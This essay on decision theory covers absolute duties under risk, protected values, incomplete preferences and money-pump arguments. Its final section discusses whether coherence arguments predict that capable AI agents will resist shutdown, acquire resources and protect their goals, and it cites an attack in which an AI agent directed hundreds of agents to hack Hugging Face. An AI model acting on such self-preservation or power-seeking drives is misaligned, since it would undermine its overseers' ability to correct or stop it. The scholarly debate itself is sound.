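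The second condition excludes some theories that do not look especially strange. Suppose a doctor has promised two dying patients that she will be with each of them at noon. A strict theory of promises may hold that she does wrong whether she goes to the first, the second or neither. A maximising theory cannot imply this, because at least one of her three options must rank no lower than the others, and any such option is right according to the theory.

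Dreier could accept excluding the officer's ranking, since he concluded that the important division is between theories that give everyone the same ranking and theories that do not. A theorist who drops the first of Brown's conditions can rewrite many more theories as maximising theories, and one who also lets outcomes include the menu can rewrite the guest's rule about apples. Each relaxation makes the label "maximising" less informative. The officer does not acquire a new end when a philosopher rewrites her duty, just as the doctor did not acquire one when we numbered her options.

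### Absolute duties under risk

The officer and the guest both knew what kind of act they were choosing. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith asked what an absolute duty requires of someone who is unsure whether an act would violate it.

Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, but permissible to kill an attacker in defence of his victims. A skier is about to start an avalanche that will bury ten people, and a ranger can stop him only by shooting him. She may shoot if he means to kill them, but not if he doesn't know of the danger, because he is then innocent. She thinks he is probably an attacker, but there is some chance that he is innocent.

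If any chance that he is innocent rules out the shot, the duty also rules out most of ordinary life, because even driving to work carries some chance of killing an innocent person. She might instead minimise that chance before considering anything else, as the councillor with lexicographic preferences put water before electricity. Then a one-in-a-billion difference in the chance would count for more than the ten people under the snow. If the duty applied only when she was certain that he was innocent, she could shoot someone who was 99% likely to be innocent.

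The natural compromise is a threshold. Say that she may shoot if the chance of his being innocent is no more than 5%. Now there are two skiers on separate slopes, each threatening a different group of ten. Each has a 4% chance of being innocent, and the two chances are independent. She may shoot the first, and she may shoot the second. But if she shoots both, the chance that she kills at least one innocent person is

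1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784,

or 7.84%. The rule allows each shot and forbids the pair.

A theory that gives the wrong a finite weight does not have this problem. If saving ten people has value V and killing an innocent person has disvalue D, one shot is worth V − 0.04D and both together are worth 2V − 0.08D. The second figure is twice the first, so both are positive or neither is, and the ranger may shoot both skiers if she may shoot one. But her duty is then no longer absolute, because a large enough V would justify killing someone she knew to be innocent.

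Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that duties of this kind protect individuals, so one should not add up risks to different people. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of being wrongly killed, and neither can complain that somebody else faces a similar chance. On this view the ranger may shoot both. The answer is attractive for two skiers, but it would also allow her to shoot fifty, despite a chance of about 87% that at least one is innocent and must never be killed. A defender can say that the fifty groups of ten in the valley make this less shocking, but an absolute duty was not supposed to depend on how many people benefit.

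The threshold could instead apply to the total risk from everything the ranger does. Once she has taken a 4% risk, she may take only about 1.04% more before the total reaches 5%. Whether she may shoot the second skier would then depend on whether she had already shot the first, although the second poses the same danger and is just as likely to be guilty. If she later learned that the first had been an attacker, that risk would no longer count and she could start again. This rule is hard to defend as a fair way to treat the second skier.

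Tenenbaum's account of Mary's marathon also treats a series of choices differently from each choice in it. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), he questions the method of multiplying an act's wrongness by its probability. He denies that a risky act is a lesser version of the forbidden one, with a fraction of its wrongness. What a person can intentionally do depends on what she knows, so someone who shoots a man she knows to be innocent and someone who shoots a probable attacker are doing different things, and the second may fall under a different principle. On this view, the absolutist doesn't have to multiply wrongness by probability, but she still needs the other principle to determine how sure the ranger must be before shooting.

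Jackson and Smith's argument makes it difficult to state a duty that is absolute, has sensible implications for small risks, and applies to two acts together as it does to each alone. It does not show that people have no absolute duties.

### Whether people keep to their refusals

Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react when someone proposes to trade a moral value for money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), they asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to pay a million dollars for a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy. In another version, he could save only one of two boys. Participants thought better of him for taking a long time to choose between the boys, but worse of him for taking a long time to choose between a boy and the money, even if he decided to save the boy.

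Tetlock calls the choice between saving a boy and saving money a taboo trade-off. It is difficult to explain with a weight why participants react differently to an administrator who saves the boy at once and one who saves him after an hour's thought, since both make the same choice. Participants apparently expected the administrator not to compare the two at all, as Weber's captain does not compare his honour with his chances of survival. But they were judging a man in a story, with nothing at stake themselves. Hospitals with limited budgets do make such choices, and McGraw and Tetlock (2005) found that people object less to some taboo exchanges when the exchange is described differently.

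In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca asked people whether they would accept certain acts, such as destroying natural forests and the species in them, if the benefits were great enough. Many said no benefit would be great enough. Baron and Spranca called a value protected if a person refuses to trade it for anything else. People with protected values also tended to think a small violation was as wrong as a large one. By contrast, if each species had a fixed weight, destroying a hundred would be a hundred times as bad as destroying one.

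These answers may show only that people had not thought of a large enough benefit. Baron and Sarah Leshner tested this in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000). When they asked participants to look for counterexamples to their own refusals, many found some and withdrew the claim that they would never make the trade. Participants were also more willing to accept a violation when it was small or unlikely. This second finding is weaker evidence against absolute values, because someone who applies an absolute value only above a threshold, such as a 5% risk, would also accept smaller risks. The first is difficult to explain away, because someone who meant "never" should not change her answer after a few minutes of trying to imagine exceptions.

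Other refusals seem firmer. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) described hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers and to Palestinian students and refugees. Some respondents regarded giving up land, or the refugees' right to return, as a betrayal of a sacred value. Adding money to a deal made these people angrier and more inclined to support violence against it. They were less opposed if the other side made a symbolic sacrifice. The money should have reduced their opposition if they had been holding out for a better price. Their response to the symbolic sacrifice suggests that they would accept some exchanges, but not that they measured land and money on one scale.

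In *The Price of Your Soul* (2012), Gregory Berns and colleagues had participants choose between pairs of statements about themselves, some trivial and some about matters such as belief in God. Participants could then earn up to $100 in real money by signing a document that contradicted their choice. Brain activity for the statements they refused to sell was higher in regions that Berns's group associates with retrieving rules than in regions associated with reward. Those regions also have other functions, so this finding is only suggestive. The refusals are better evidence because they cost the participants money, but a $100 offer cannot distinguish someone who would never sign from someone who would sign for $10,000.

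## Gaps in a ranking, and whether they can be exploited

Someone who would not sell her belief in God for any sum still ranks her options, because she puts the belief above any amount of money. Other people have trouble ranking their options at all. Suppose a graduate is offered a job as an accountant at $60,000 a year and a place in an orchestra at $30,000. She has tried both kinds of work and thought about the offers for weeks, and she does not think either would be better. The offers may therefore seem equally good.

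### The small-improvement argument

Now the accounting firm raises its offer to $62,000. The job is better than it was at $60,000, but it is still not better than the orchestra, because she was not hesitating over $2,000. If the original job and the orchestra had been equally good, anything better than one would have been better than the other, just as anything heavier than a kilo of flour is heavier than a kilo of sugar. So the original job and the orchestra were not equally good, although neither was better.

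The same reasoning applies to preferences. If the graduate prefers neither offer, and the raise does not give her a preference, then she was not indifferent between them. Her preferences have a gap, so they are incomplete.

One objection is that the graduate may not know which career is better. Someone looking at two large jars of beans may be unable to tell which holds more, even after three beans are added to one of them, yet each jar holds a definite number. A defender of the argument can reply that counting the beans would settle the question, whereas the graduate might know exactly how each career would go and still be unable to say which was better. The objection is also weaker when the argument is about her preferences, since she is less likely to be mistaken about those than about the value of a career.

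### Incomparable, on a par, or vague

Philosophers disagree about how to understand such cases, and their inconsistent terminology makes the disagreement harder to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that some authors, including Joseph Raz, use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, while others, including Ruth Chang, distinguish them. Two things can be comparable without a common unit of measurement, since they can be ranked without numbers.

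Raz treats the graduate's situation as the mark of incomparability. Neither career is better, but a third option, such as the accounting job with a raise, is better than one of them and not better than the other. Her reasons then make both careers worth choosing without favouring either, and neither choice is a mistake.

Accounting and music can sometimes be compared. If the orchestra played once a year in an unheated hall and paid nothing, accounting would clearly be better. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses easy cases like this to argue that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared in creativity. She starts with a sculptor so bad that Mozart is obviously more creative, then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. Chang holds that a small improvement in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so,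 Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. By the small-improvement argument, neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, so Chang concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, asks whether this is a version of the ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. If it is vague which pairs are comparable, each step from the bad sculptor to Michelangelo could seem to preserve comparability even though it is lost somewhere along the way.

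John Broome thinks the graduate's case is one of vagueness. Just as a man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, it may be neither true nor false that the orchestra is the better career. If the orchestra's offer stays fixed while the accountant's salary varies, the orchestra is better at $20,000 and accounting is better at $200,000. There is a range of hard cases in between, and it seems impossible to name the exact salary at which that range ends.

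Broome argues that if the edges of the range are blurred, the whole range must be. Suppose that at $60,000 it is definitely false that either career is better. At a higher salary near the edge, say $74,000, it is unclear whether accounting is better, but still definitely false that the orchestra is. Broome holds that when one side of a comparison is definitely false and the other is merely unclear, the other is true. Accounting would then be better at $74,000, so the edge would not be blurred there. The argument is weakest in relying on this principle, because knowing that accounting may be better and is certainly no worse would be a good reason to choose it, but would not obviously make it better.

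Broome still defends his view in a volume edited by Andersson and Herlitz, which includes a reply by Chang. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, but thinks that stipulating an answer can settle a borderline case and not a hard choice. We could settle whether a man is bald by stipulating that anyone with fewer than 10,000 hairs counts as bald, but if the graduate stipulated that accounting counts as better, she would still be wondering which career was better.

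Chang's observation seems right about careers, though Broome could say that people keep wondering because they wrongly expect an answer. The three accounts are hard to tell apart by observing the graduate's choices, because under each one the graduate may choose either job and not be swayed by $2,000.

### Several utility functions at once

A single utility function cannot represent the graduate's preferences, because it must give one job a higher number than the other or give both the same number. Theorists instead use a set of functions and say that she prefers one option to another only if the functions agree. Robert Aumann proposed a model of this kind in 1962. For any two options X and Y, which may be gambles,

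X is at least as good as Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least Y's for every utility function in the set.

If some functions favour X and others favour Y, there is a gap.

Suppose the graduate scores each job on income, at one point per $10,000, and on how fulfilling the work is. She gives accounting 3 for fulfilment and the orchestra 6. She thinks income should get between 40% and 60% of the weight, but no exact figure seems right to her.

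| | Income counts for 40% | Income counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting at $60,000 | 4.20 | 4.80 |
| Accounting at $62,000 | 4.28 | 4.92 |
| Orchestra at $30,000 | 4.80 | 4.20 |

Both columns rank accounting at $62,000 above accounting at $60,000, so the graduate prefers the higher salary. The columns differ on whether either accounting job is better than the orchestra. Accounting ranks above the orchestra in both columns only if it pays more than $75,000, and below it in both only if it pays less than $50,000. Her ranking therefore has a gap $25,000 wide, whereas a person with complete preferences would switch jobs at a single salary.

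Her preferences are still transitive, because if every function ranks X above Y and Y above Z, every function also ranks X above Z. Broome could read each function as one way of making a vague comparison exact.

Truman Bewley's model has one utility function but several probability distributions. For example, someone comparing two insurance policies may know how much she dislikes risk but not how likely she is to fall ill. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) explain in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* that later theorists combined this model with one that allows several utility functions, so that an option is preferable only if it does at least as well under every pairing of a utility function with a probability distribution.

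The method has an odd consequence for gambles. Suppose the graduate could also teach music for $45,000, with 4.5 for fulfilment, which gives a total of 4.5 in both columns. A coin toss between accounting at $62,000 and the orchestra has an expected utility of 4.54 in the first column and 4.56 in the second. She therefore prefers the coin toss to teaching, although she prefers neither of the jobs it could give her to teaching. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) treats this kind of result as a reason to look for another theory. It proves that, if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, the independence condition conflicts with the principle that a person should prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. A defender of the set of functions can say that the coin toss is a hedge, since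 it does fairly well whatever weight income deserves, but the graduate will end up with only one of the two jobs, and she prefers neither to teaching.

### Looking for gaps in people's choices

Experimenters who make people choose always get a choice, so they cannot observe a gap directly. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let subjects postpone a choice between lotteries at a small cost, and found that preferences were significantly incomplete. Someone who was indifferent would have no reason to pay for the delay, because either lottery would do. But a subject might pay because she expected to know her preference better later, and she may already have a preference now.

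*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) used a similar design with 75 decisions, in which subjects could answer "I'm not choosing now". The experimenters then drew one decision at random, and anyone who had postponed it had to choose and pay a fee of half a euro or half a pound. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), some subjects had to choose every time and others could defer. Most of those who deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating rather than by contradicting themselves, and a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained most of them better than the standard model. There was some evidence that subjects who had to choose became more consistent as the experiment went on, so some apparent gaps may be preferences that people have not yet worked out.

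Nielsen and Rigotti tried to do without the fee. More than 1,300 people compared gambles on whether an online dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was and $14 if it was not. Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each person's preferences from her answers, used the estimate to predict her choice in a question she never saw, and paid her according to that prediction. This gave her a reason to state her preference when she knew it, and to report when she could not rank the gambles. She could also report indifference.

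In the main sample, 39% of subjects reported at least one gap, but gaps appeared in only about 3% of all comparisons. With more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76% of subjects reported a gap. Subjects took longest over the comparisons they said they could not make, which suggests that they were not just saving effort. Gaps were almost as common among subjects who felt certain of their beliefs (36%) as among the rest (43%), and a version with known probabilities produced the same share. Nielsen and Rigotti infer that the gaps came mainly from uncertainty about how much risk to take, not about how likely a verb was.

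The same subjects also made the comparisons without the option of reporting a gap or a tie. In this round they violated transitivity far more often, and the gaps and ties they had reported could explain about a third of these violations. Between the two rounds, 95% reversed at least one clear preference. Nielsen and Rigotti count these reversals as hidden incompleteness, but a slip or a change of mind would produce the same reversals. They do point out that people reversed themselves most on the questions where others reported gaps, which we would not expect if the reversals were random slips.

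A person who cannot choose between two options may be indifferent between them rather than unable to rank them. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou 2021), 138 people picked as many options as they liked from 50 menus of gift cards. Of the 100 whose choices came close to maximising utility, 83% were indifferent between at least two options. An experiment that counted every such tie as a gap in the ranking would find far too many gaps.

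Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found possible gaps in about half their participants, compared with 39% in the word-of-the-day study. These participants' choices conflict with models that assume both complete preferences and certainty independence, which requires that combining two options with the same chance of a fixed prize not change which one a person prefers. The participants might have violated either assumption, so their choices alone do not prove that they had gaps. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reported signs of both incomplete and intransitive preferences in the same data. Theorists usually give up either completeness or transitivity and keep the other, and no model in the standard framework yet gives up both.

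These experiments make it likely that many people have some gaps, though apparently few in simple choices between sums of money. They don't show whether having gaps is a mistake.

### A circle of three jobs

One way to argue that certain preferences are irrational is to show that they can make a person pay for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells an example from 1955. A university offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 a year (A). She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), because it has more prestige and pays only a little less. For the same reason, she prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more.

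The dean charges her $20 for each exchange. She pays to swap A for C, then C for B, and then B for A. After this series of trades, known as a money pump, she has her original offer, is $60 poorer, and would pay to start again.

The candidate could avoid this loss if she knew about the offers in advance. Suppose only the last exchange costs money. She can foresee that once she holds B, she will pay to get A back. Swapping C for B would therefore leave her with A minus $20, and she prefers C to that. So she accepts C and stops, having paid nothing.

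Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers, which he and Wlodek Rabinowicz published in 2020. The dean first says that if she pays him $20, she can keep A and he will make no more offers. If she refuses, he will offer her B in place of A, and if she refuses that, he will offer her C. Any exchange ends the series. She works backwards:

- At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A.
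- At the second offer she is therefore really choosing between B and C, and would take B.
- At the first offer she is really choosing between A minus $20 and B. As long as she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays.

She could have kept A without paying anything by refusing all three offers. Her foresight causes her loss here. She also doesn't need to trust her own judgement after making a mistake, because each choice she is supposed to make ends the series.

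The method works for a circle of preferences of any length, and Mary's preferences between singing and training for her marathon form a very long one. Tenenbaum thought she could be rational if she trained often enough, but Gustafsson would say that her preferences are at fault, however well she manages them.

Richard Pettigrew has objected that a person may think she is unlikely ever to meet such a dean. He is right that her risk of losing money is small, but Gustafsson's claim is about her preferences, and he argues that whether they are rational should not depend on whom she happens to meet.

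Others worry that the method would condemn everyone. Suppose someone makes a woman an endless series of offers, each adding a dollar to her winnings, but will take back all the winnings and charge her a fee if she accepts every offer. At each step, another dollar looks worth having. Gustafsson replies that if she expected to accept all the later offers, she would have a reason to refuse the first, so she cannot be rationally required to accept them all. Wherever she stops, she still forgoes a dollar she could have had. He concludes that her preferences are shown to be irrational only if she pays an exploiter for something she could have kept, and that missing a sure gain is not enough.

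### Trading round a gap

The graduate's preferences are not circular, but she may still be open to a loss. Suppose she has accepted the accounting job at $62,000 (A). A recruiter offers to exchange it for the orchestra (B), and she may agree, because she does not prefer A to B. He then offers her the accounting job back at $60,000 (A-minus). She may agree again, because she does not prefer B to A-minus, and she would then have the job she started with at $2,000 less a year.

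Someone indifferent between A and B could not be exploited this way. She would refuse the second exchange because she would prefer B to A-minus, which is worse than A, and she regards A and B as equally good.

But the graduate's preferences don't require her to make either exchange, whereas the candidate's preferences required her to pay the dean. The graduate loses nothing if she refuses either exchange. Gustafsson admits that a permissive pump is a poor scheme for the exploiter, who may end up having only swapped an orchestra job for an accounting job.

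He also thinks that foresight should stop the graduate from making the first exchange. It might lead to A-minus, which is worse than the job she has, and it cannot lead to a job she prefers. Gustafsson defends a rule of precaution against such steps. He argues that making both exchanges would be irrational, so at least one of them must be irrational. It cannot be the second, because by then A is gone and she doesn't prefer either remaining job to the other. The first exchange must therefore be irrational, and he thinks this holds even if she then refuses the second.

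Gustafsson then uses this caution to build a pump with no optional steps. The graduate again starts with accounting at $62,000 and knows that the recruiter will make up to four offers. If she accepts one, the series ends.

| Offer | If she accepts |
|---|---|
| First | Accounting at $61,000 |
| Second | Accounting at $60,000 |
| Third | Orchestra at $30,000 |
| Fourth | Orchestra at $29,000 |

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps her $62,000. She might accept or refuse the fourth, since she has no preference between the orchestra and her present job. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave her with $29,000 in the orchestra, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the orchestra at $30,000. By the rule of precaution, she would accept the third offer. At the second offer, she would therefore be choosing between accounting at $60,000 and the orchestra at $30,000, and might take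 either. Refusing the first offer might then leave her with accounting at $60,000, and could not lead to anything she prefers to $61,000. So she accepts the first offer and loses $1,000 a year.

This is a better argument for completeness than the two exchanges, because her preferences and the rule of precaution together require the loss. But it works only if she expects that she might accept the fourth offer.

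### Keeping to a plan

The candidate or the graduate could decide at the start to refuse every offer and then keep to that decision. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Its drawback for the candidate is that if she reaches the dean's last offer, she will prefer C to A and will have to choose against that preference to keep to her plan.

Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, since her preferences are supposed to include everything she cares about. A defender can reply that the plan leaves her better off than paying the dean would have. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that at the last offer her alternative is C, which she prefers. She might instead change her preferences when she makes the plan. That would save her $20, but she would be conceding that something was wrong with her original preferences.

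Or she might say that "A after paying for what was free" is a different outcome from A minus $20, and a worse one. The same kind of redescription kept Maurice's preferences from being circular, and it needs the same kind of limit here. Gustafsson argues that once she knows she would not end up with A anyway, it makes no sense to mind having paid for it. But some people do mind being fooled in itself, and they are not obviously irrational.

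### Never taking less than she has turned down

For the graduate, it is enough to follow a much weaker policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down.

In the first pump, she may exchange accounting at $62,000 for the orchestra. Having turned down accounting at $62,000, she may not then take it at $60,000, so she stays in the orchestra and loses nothing. In the series of four offers, she could not take the orchestra at $29,000 after refusing it at $30,000, nor accounting at $60,000 after refusing it at $61,000. If she refuses the first offer, she will therefore end up with either the orchestra at $30,000 or accounting at $62,000. The orchestra at $30,000 is no worse than accounting at $61,000, and accounting at $62,000 is better, so she has no reason to pay.

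The policy never makes her choose against a preference, provided that her preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she takes her later choices into account. Suppose it did make her choose Y over X, although she prefers X, because X is worse than some option R that she turned down earlier. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than R. Everything she could now get would then be worse than R, and she would have foreseen this and not turned R down. The same reasoning applies to longer series of offers.

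If she does not know what offers are coming, she may turn down something good and find only worse things later. But then her ignorance causes the loss, not the gap in her ranking.

The policy does not help the candidate with circular preferences. After she refuses B, it does not allow her to take C, which she ranks below B, so she has to keep A even though she prefers C. The proof above does not apply to her because her preferences are not transitive.

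The main objection is that the policy makes choice depend on the past. Suppose two graduates with the same preferences are each choosing today between the orchestra and accounting at $60,000. One turned down accounting at $62,000 yesterday, so the policy requires her to join the orchestra. The other never had that offer and may take either job. Neither can now get the $62,000 job, and Gustafsson considers it a sunk cost, like the price of a theatre ticket for a play one no longer wants to see. He makes this objection to a similar policy, under which a person follows her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. He thinks it is not irrational to depart when she has no preference either way, but he accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if it were.

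The comparison with sunk costs is not entirely fair. People who sit through a play they dislike because they paid for the ticket end up with something worse than they could have had. The graduate uses the past only to choose between two jobs when her preferences don't settle the choice. The ranger's limit on total risk also made a later choice depend on an earlier one, but that was unfair to one of the skiers, whereas nobody has a complaint if the graduate joins the orchestra because of yesterday's offer.

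Gustafsson could accept all this and still say the policy is only a useful habit. He would argue that if it would not be irrational to drop the policy at the last offer, she cannot rely on it to make the first refusal rational. This reply counts against the claim that reason requires the policy, but less so against the claim that she can protect herself, since a graduate who knows she keeps to the policy also knows she will not lose the $1,000.

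The risk of exploitation is a strong reason to think that preferences must not run in a circle, but only a weak reason to think that they must be complete. Someone with a gap in her ranking can avoid every such loss without acting against any of her preferences, which is not possible for someone whose preferences run in a circle.

### Ties, gambles and tiny risks

Transitivity also rules out some preferences that don't form a cycle. Gustafsson describes someone who cannot taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. She cares only about the taste, so she is indifferent within each of the first two pairs and would not pay to swap one option for the other.

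But suppose a fair draw of a red, white or blue ball decides how many lumps she gets.

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second gamble | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third gamble | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The first gamble gives her a cup she likes just as well as the second gamble's if the ball is red or white, and one she likes better if it is blue, so she should prefer the first gamble. By the same reasoning, she should prefer the second to the third and the third to the first, so her preferences form a circle after all. The only further premise is that she prefers a gamble that is never worse and sometimes better. The argument does not assume completeness, so transitivity has fairly strong support even where ties are involved. Gustafsson does have to assume completeness to rule out every failure of transitivity, including those in which a person cannot compare the first option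 with the last.

The independence condition has less support, and subjects who choose in Allais's pattern violate it. In another of Gustafsson's examples, a woman prefers $1 million for certain to a coin toss for $3 million, because she does not want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she might get nothing either way.

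Suppose she holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of taking her to the coin toss, which gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million overall. If she reaches the toss, someone will offer her $1 million instead, and she knows that she will accept. Keeping the ticket therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than a one-in-three chance of $3 million. She will pay a small fee now to prevent the later offer, although she could keep her chance of $3 million for free by refusing the million.

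This pump does not assume completeness either, but resolute choice is a more serious answer to it. The woman can say from the start which plan she likes best, whereas the candidate would prefer another job to whichever of the three she picks. Still, to carry out her plan, the woman would have to turn down a guaranteed million when she prefers it to the toss. The dispute is over whether she can rationally do that, so the pump supports independence only for those who agree with Gustafsson about plans. The expected utility theorem needs a stronger form of independence, which is even less secure because his argument for it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

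For continuity, Gustafsson offers only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument". It applies to the councillor who would not accept any risk of a dam for the sake of a small plant. If the district had the plant but faced a one-in-a-billion risk of a dam, she would pay some fixed sum to remove that risk, and she would pay the same sum if the risk were one in a trillion. Someone could therefore collect that sum for removing almost no risk. Paying it may be a foolish use of the district's budget, but the councillor gets something she cares about, because there is no longer any chance of a dam.

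## Whether coherence arguments apply to AI agents

Gustafsson uses money pumps to judge whether a person's preferences are rational. Some AI safety researchers have instead used them to predict that sufficiently capable machines will end up with preferences nobody can exploit.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) that systems able to improve themselves would converge on the design described by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. He expected it to resist being turned off unless its designers took great care, because it could win no more games once it was off. He also expected it to copy itself onto other machines and take any resources that would help it play.

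Omohundro described three pressures that make agents more consistent. Someone with circular preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago will waste time driving from one to the next, and rivals can take her money. Markets and natural selection tend to remove such faults, but only those that competitors are already exploiting. A machine that can inspect and rewrite its own code would also remove faults nobody has yet exploited, if doing so took few enough resources.

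Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) returns to the hospital administrator from Tetlock's experiment. Suppose the administrator wants only to save as many lives as he can with $100 million. If he pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one boy and refuses to pay $100,000 for a dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. Once he has made every such improvement, an observer can describe his spending with a single price, such as $500,000 a life. Yudkowsky notes that the administrator need not have that price in mind. Yudkowsky also denies having proved that people should pursue utility instead of the things they already want, so he defends only a formal single end.

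The argument as a whole has four steps:

1. Sufficiently capable agents will not keep losing things they value for nothing.
2. Agents that do not maximise expected utility are liable to lose things in this way.
3. Sufficiently capable agents will therefore behave like maximisers of expected utility.
4. Such maximisers will protect themselves, gather resources and resist changes to their goals, which makes them dangerous to people who want something else.

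In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro wrote that these tendencies will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he did not think the danger was inevitable.

### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked step 2 in a 2023 post, *There are no coherence theorems*. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems as showing that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. Thornley examined those theorems and found no such result among them.

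The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not mention losses. Arbital's online introduction, *Coherence theorems*, uses "coherence theorem" for two kinds of result. Some link inconsistent choices to dominated strategies, while others, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, translate consistent choices into a mathematical form.

Other results do concern losses, but only those that come from inconsistent beliefs. Someone who is 60% confident that a coin will land heads and 70% confident that it will land tails might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 70 cents for one worth $1 on tails. She would then have spent $1.30 to receive $1, whichever way the coin lands. This gives her a reason to make her probabilities add up to 100%, but it doesn't constrain her preferences. The complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that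 preferences are complete and transitive.

Defenders of step 2 therefore need money pumps, which rely on assumptions about how an agent chooses. Thornley's policy of never taking an option worse than one already turned down protected the graduate, and he thinks an AI agent could follow it too. Such an agent could have gaps in its ranking, and so not maximise expected utility, without ever choosing a dominated strategy.

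Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of the post that if an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him complete a circle of trades, and he did not expect the agent to object. He thought this would establish completeness, and the complete class theorem could then supply the rest of the argument. Thornley answered that an agent following his policy would refuse one of the swaps.

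Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent doing something incoherent but not dominated. Without one, he suggested, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences.

The graduate is close to such a case. She might choose accounting at $60,000 over the orchestra one year, and the orchestra over accounting at $62,000 the next. No utility function for the jobs fits both choices, yet neither choice is a mistake by itself. But if she knew both offers in advance, and cared only about her total pay and how long she spent in each job, she would have done better to join the orchestra first and the accounting firm second. She would still have spent a year in each job, and would have earned $2,000 more.

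Thornley's policy would also prevent this loss, as long as she applied it to the two years together, and it would make her look more like a maximiser. The hospital example works the same way. If a budget can be divided finely enough and wastes nothing, an observer can always find prices that fit it, even if the administrator has no complete ranking of the alternatives. This result applies to one plan at a time. Next year's budget might fit different prices, so an observer could not use this year's prices to predict it.

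Another participant objected that Thornley's agent must foresee the offers, reason backwards from them and keep to its policy, and would still differ only slightly from a maximiser. Thornley agreed that this was true of an agent with one gap, but said that an agent with many gaps might behave quite differently. He mainly denied that the threat of exploitation would later turn a powerful agent with gaps into a maximiser. But he conceded that someone who built the most powerful agent they could, with little understanding of it, might well end up with something close to a maximiser. Given this concession, the case for expecting maximisers depends more on how developers build agents than on any theorem.

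### A utility function for any behaviour

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah objected to the inference from step 3 to step 4. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument that an agent can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is directed at a goal.

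For example, a robot that lies on the floor twitching maximises its utility if we give a utility of 1 to the exact history of its twitches and 0 to every other history. The woman who drives in circles is also coherent if she most values the history in which she drives from city to city and comes back poorer. Assigning utilities this way gives an interpreter the same freedom as splitting Maurice's options without limit.

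A defender of the argument could allow utilities only for states of the world at a single time. Then the woman in the car has wasted her money, because she is back where she started with less of it. But this restriction excludes too much, because an agent may care whether someone won an election fairly or kept a promise, and those depend on what happened earlier. To predict danger, the defender needs a further reason to think that a machine will care mainly about results.

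Training may make AI agents more coherent. If developers reward a program for achieving results, strategies that go in circles will score badly and training will tend to remove them. One reply to Shah cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Levine writes that another AI agent, not a human, gave hundreds of AI agents the goal of hacking the site. The attack is good evidence that some existing systems can pursue a result effectively. It is weaker evidence that each of them has one stable utility function, since they took up a goal that another agent gave them. A person with several final ends can also spend a week working on one of them, so pursuing one goal for a time doesn't show that an agent has only one.

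In later comments, Shah said that deep reinforcement learning, in which developers train a neural network by rewarding its actions, would likely produce strongly goal-directed systems. He still objects to deriving the danger from coherence alone.

### Pressure towards consistency

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagreed with Shah about how much coherence matters. She accepted that a coherent agent could behave in any way, but asked what an incoherent agent would probably become if something made it more consistent. Her example is a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. It is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated to balls. It would still want roughly what it wanted before, but would waste less.

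Waste also makes an agent less effective. In another of Grace's examples, a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities spends much of its effort introducing and then reversing policies. She therefore expects that agents will usually become more goal-directed as they become more coherent.

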